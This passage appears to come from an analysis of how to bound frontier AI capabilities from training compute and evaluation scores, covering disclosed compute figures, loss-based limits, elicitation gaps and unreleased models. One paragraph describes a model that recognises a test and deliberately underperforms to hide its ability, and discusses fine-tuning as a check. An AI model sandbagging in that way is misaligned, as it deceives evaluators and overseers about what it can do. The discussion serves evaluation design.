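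The disclosure is good evidence against assuming that models below 10²⁶ FLOP are safe. It is weaker evidence about how much compute the most capable models need. Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion under backslashN's post that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more.

backslashN worries that the figures undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods are worth a factor of 3, matching it still takes 10²⁶. By the same arithmetic, three more gains of that size would reduce the requirement to about 4 × 10²⁴, so Nesov's reply may hold for only a limited time.

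A limit on pretraining loss would account for better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o.

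### What breaks a bound

A new training method can raise the best score at a fixed budget, as happened in mathematics. More new models than expected would then score above the old frontier. If 10% of new models at some level of compute are above a curve meant to have only 2% above it, the evaluator should refit the curve. Evaluators can detect this only after developers have built and tested the models, so a bound on future models needs a margin added in advance.

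If every team elicits its agents poorly, with weak scaffolds or small token budgets, even the highest percentile of their scores will be too low to serve as an upper bound. Testing more models in the same way won't fix this. An evaluator can learn more by giving a separate team time and money to raise the scores of a few strong models. If the scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the bound needs a larger margin.

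A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. Suppose it could solve 80% of the tasks but fails half of those on purpose and scores 40%. This cuts its odds of success from 4 to 0.67, a factor of 6. The central margins in the worked example multiply the odds by only 2.8, which would give an upper bound of 65%, below the 80% the model can actually solve.

Better tools may not help if the model keeps deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning on correct solutions is a stronger check, because a large improvement after very little training suggests the model already had the ability. The absence of a large improvement doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. A frontier built from many unrelated models gives some protection, since one model's low score hardly affects the 98th percentile. It gives much less if most models at that level of compute come from one developer and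 share the same behaviour.

**Undisclosed compute.** A frontier is only as accurate as the compute figures on its horizontal axis. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and now thinks the true figure may be a quarter of that. If the lower figure is right, plotting the models' scores at the higher one would put them too far to the right and make the frontier too low at smaller budgets. Compute counts are also hard to compare because training can use 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, and chips perform 8-bit operations faster.

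Public hints can mislead as well. According to a March 2025 note in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the company's 2026 models stayed below that level. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it leaves open whether the model's large advance came from greater size, in which case it might be temporary, or from better methods.

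Public frontiers omit unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models in Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An outside evaluator can bound what the public can do with released models, but needs the developer's internal scores and compute figures to bound what the developer can do.
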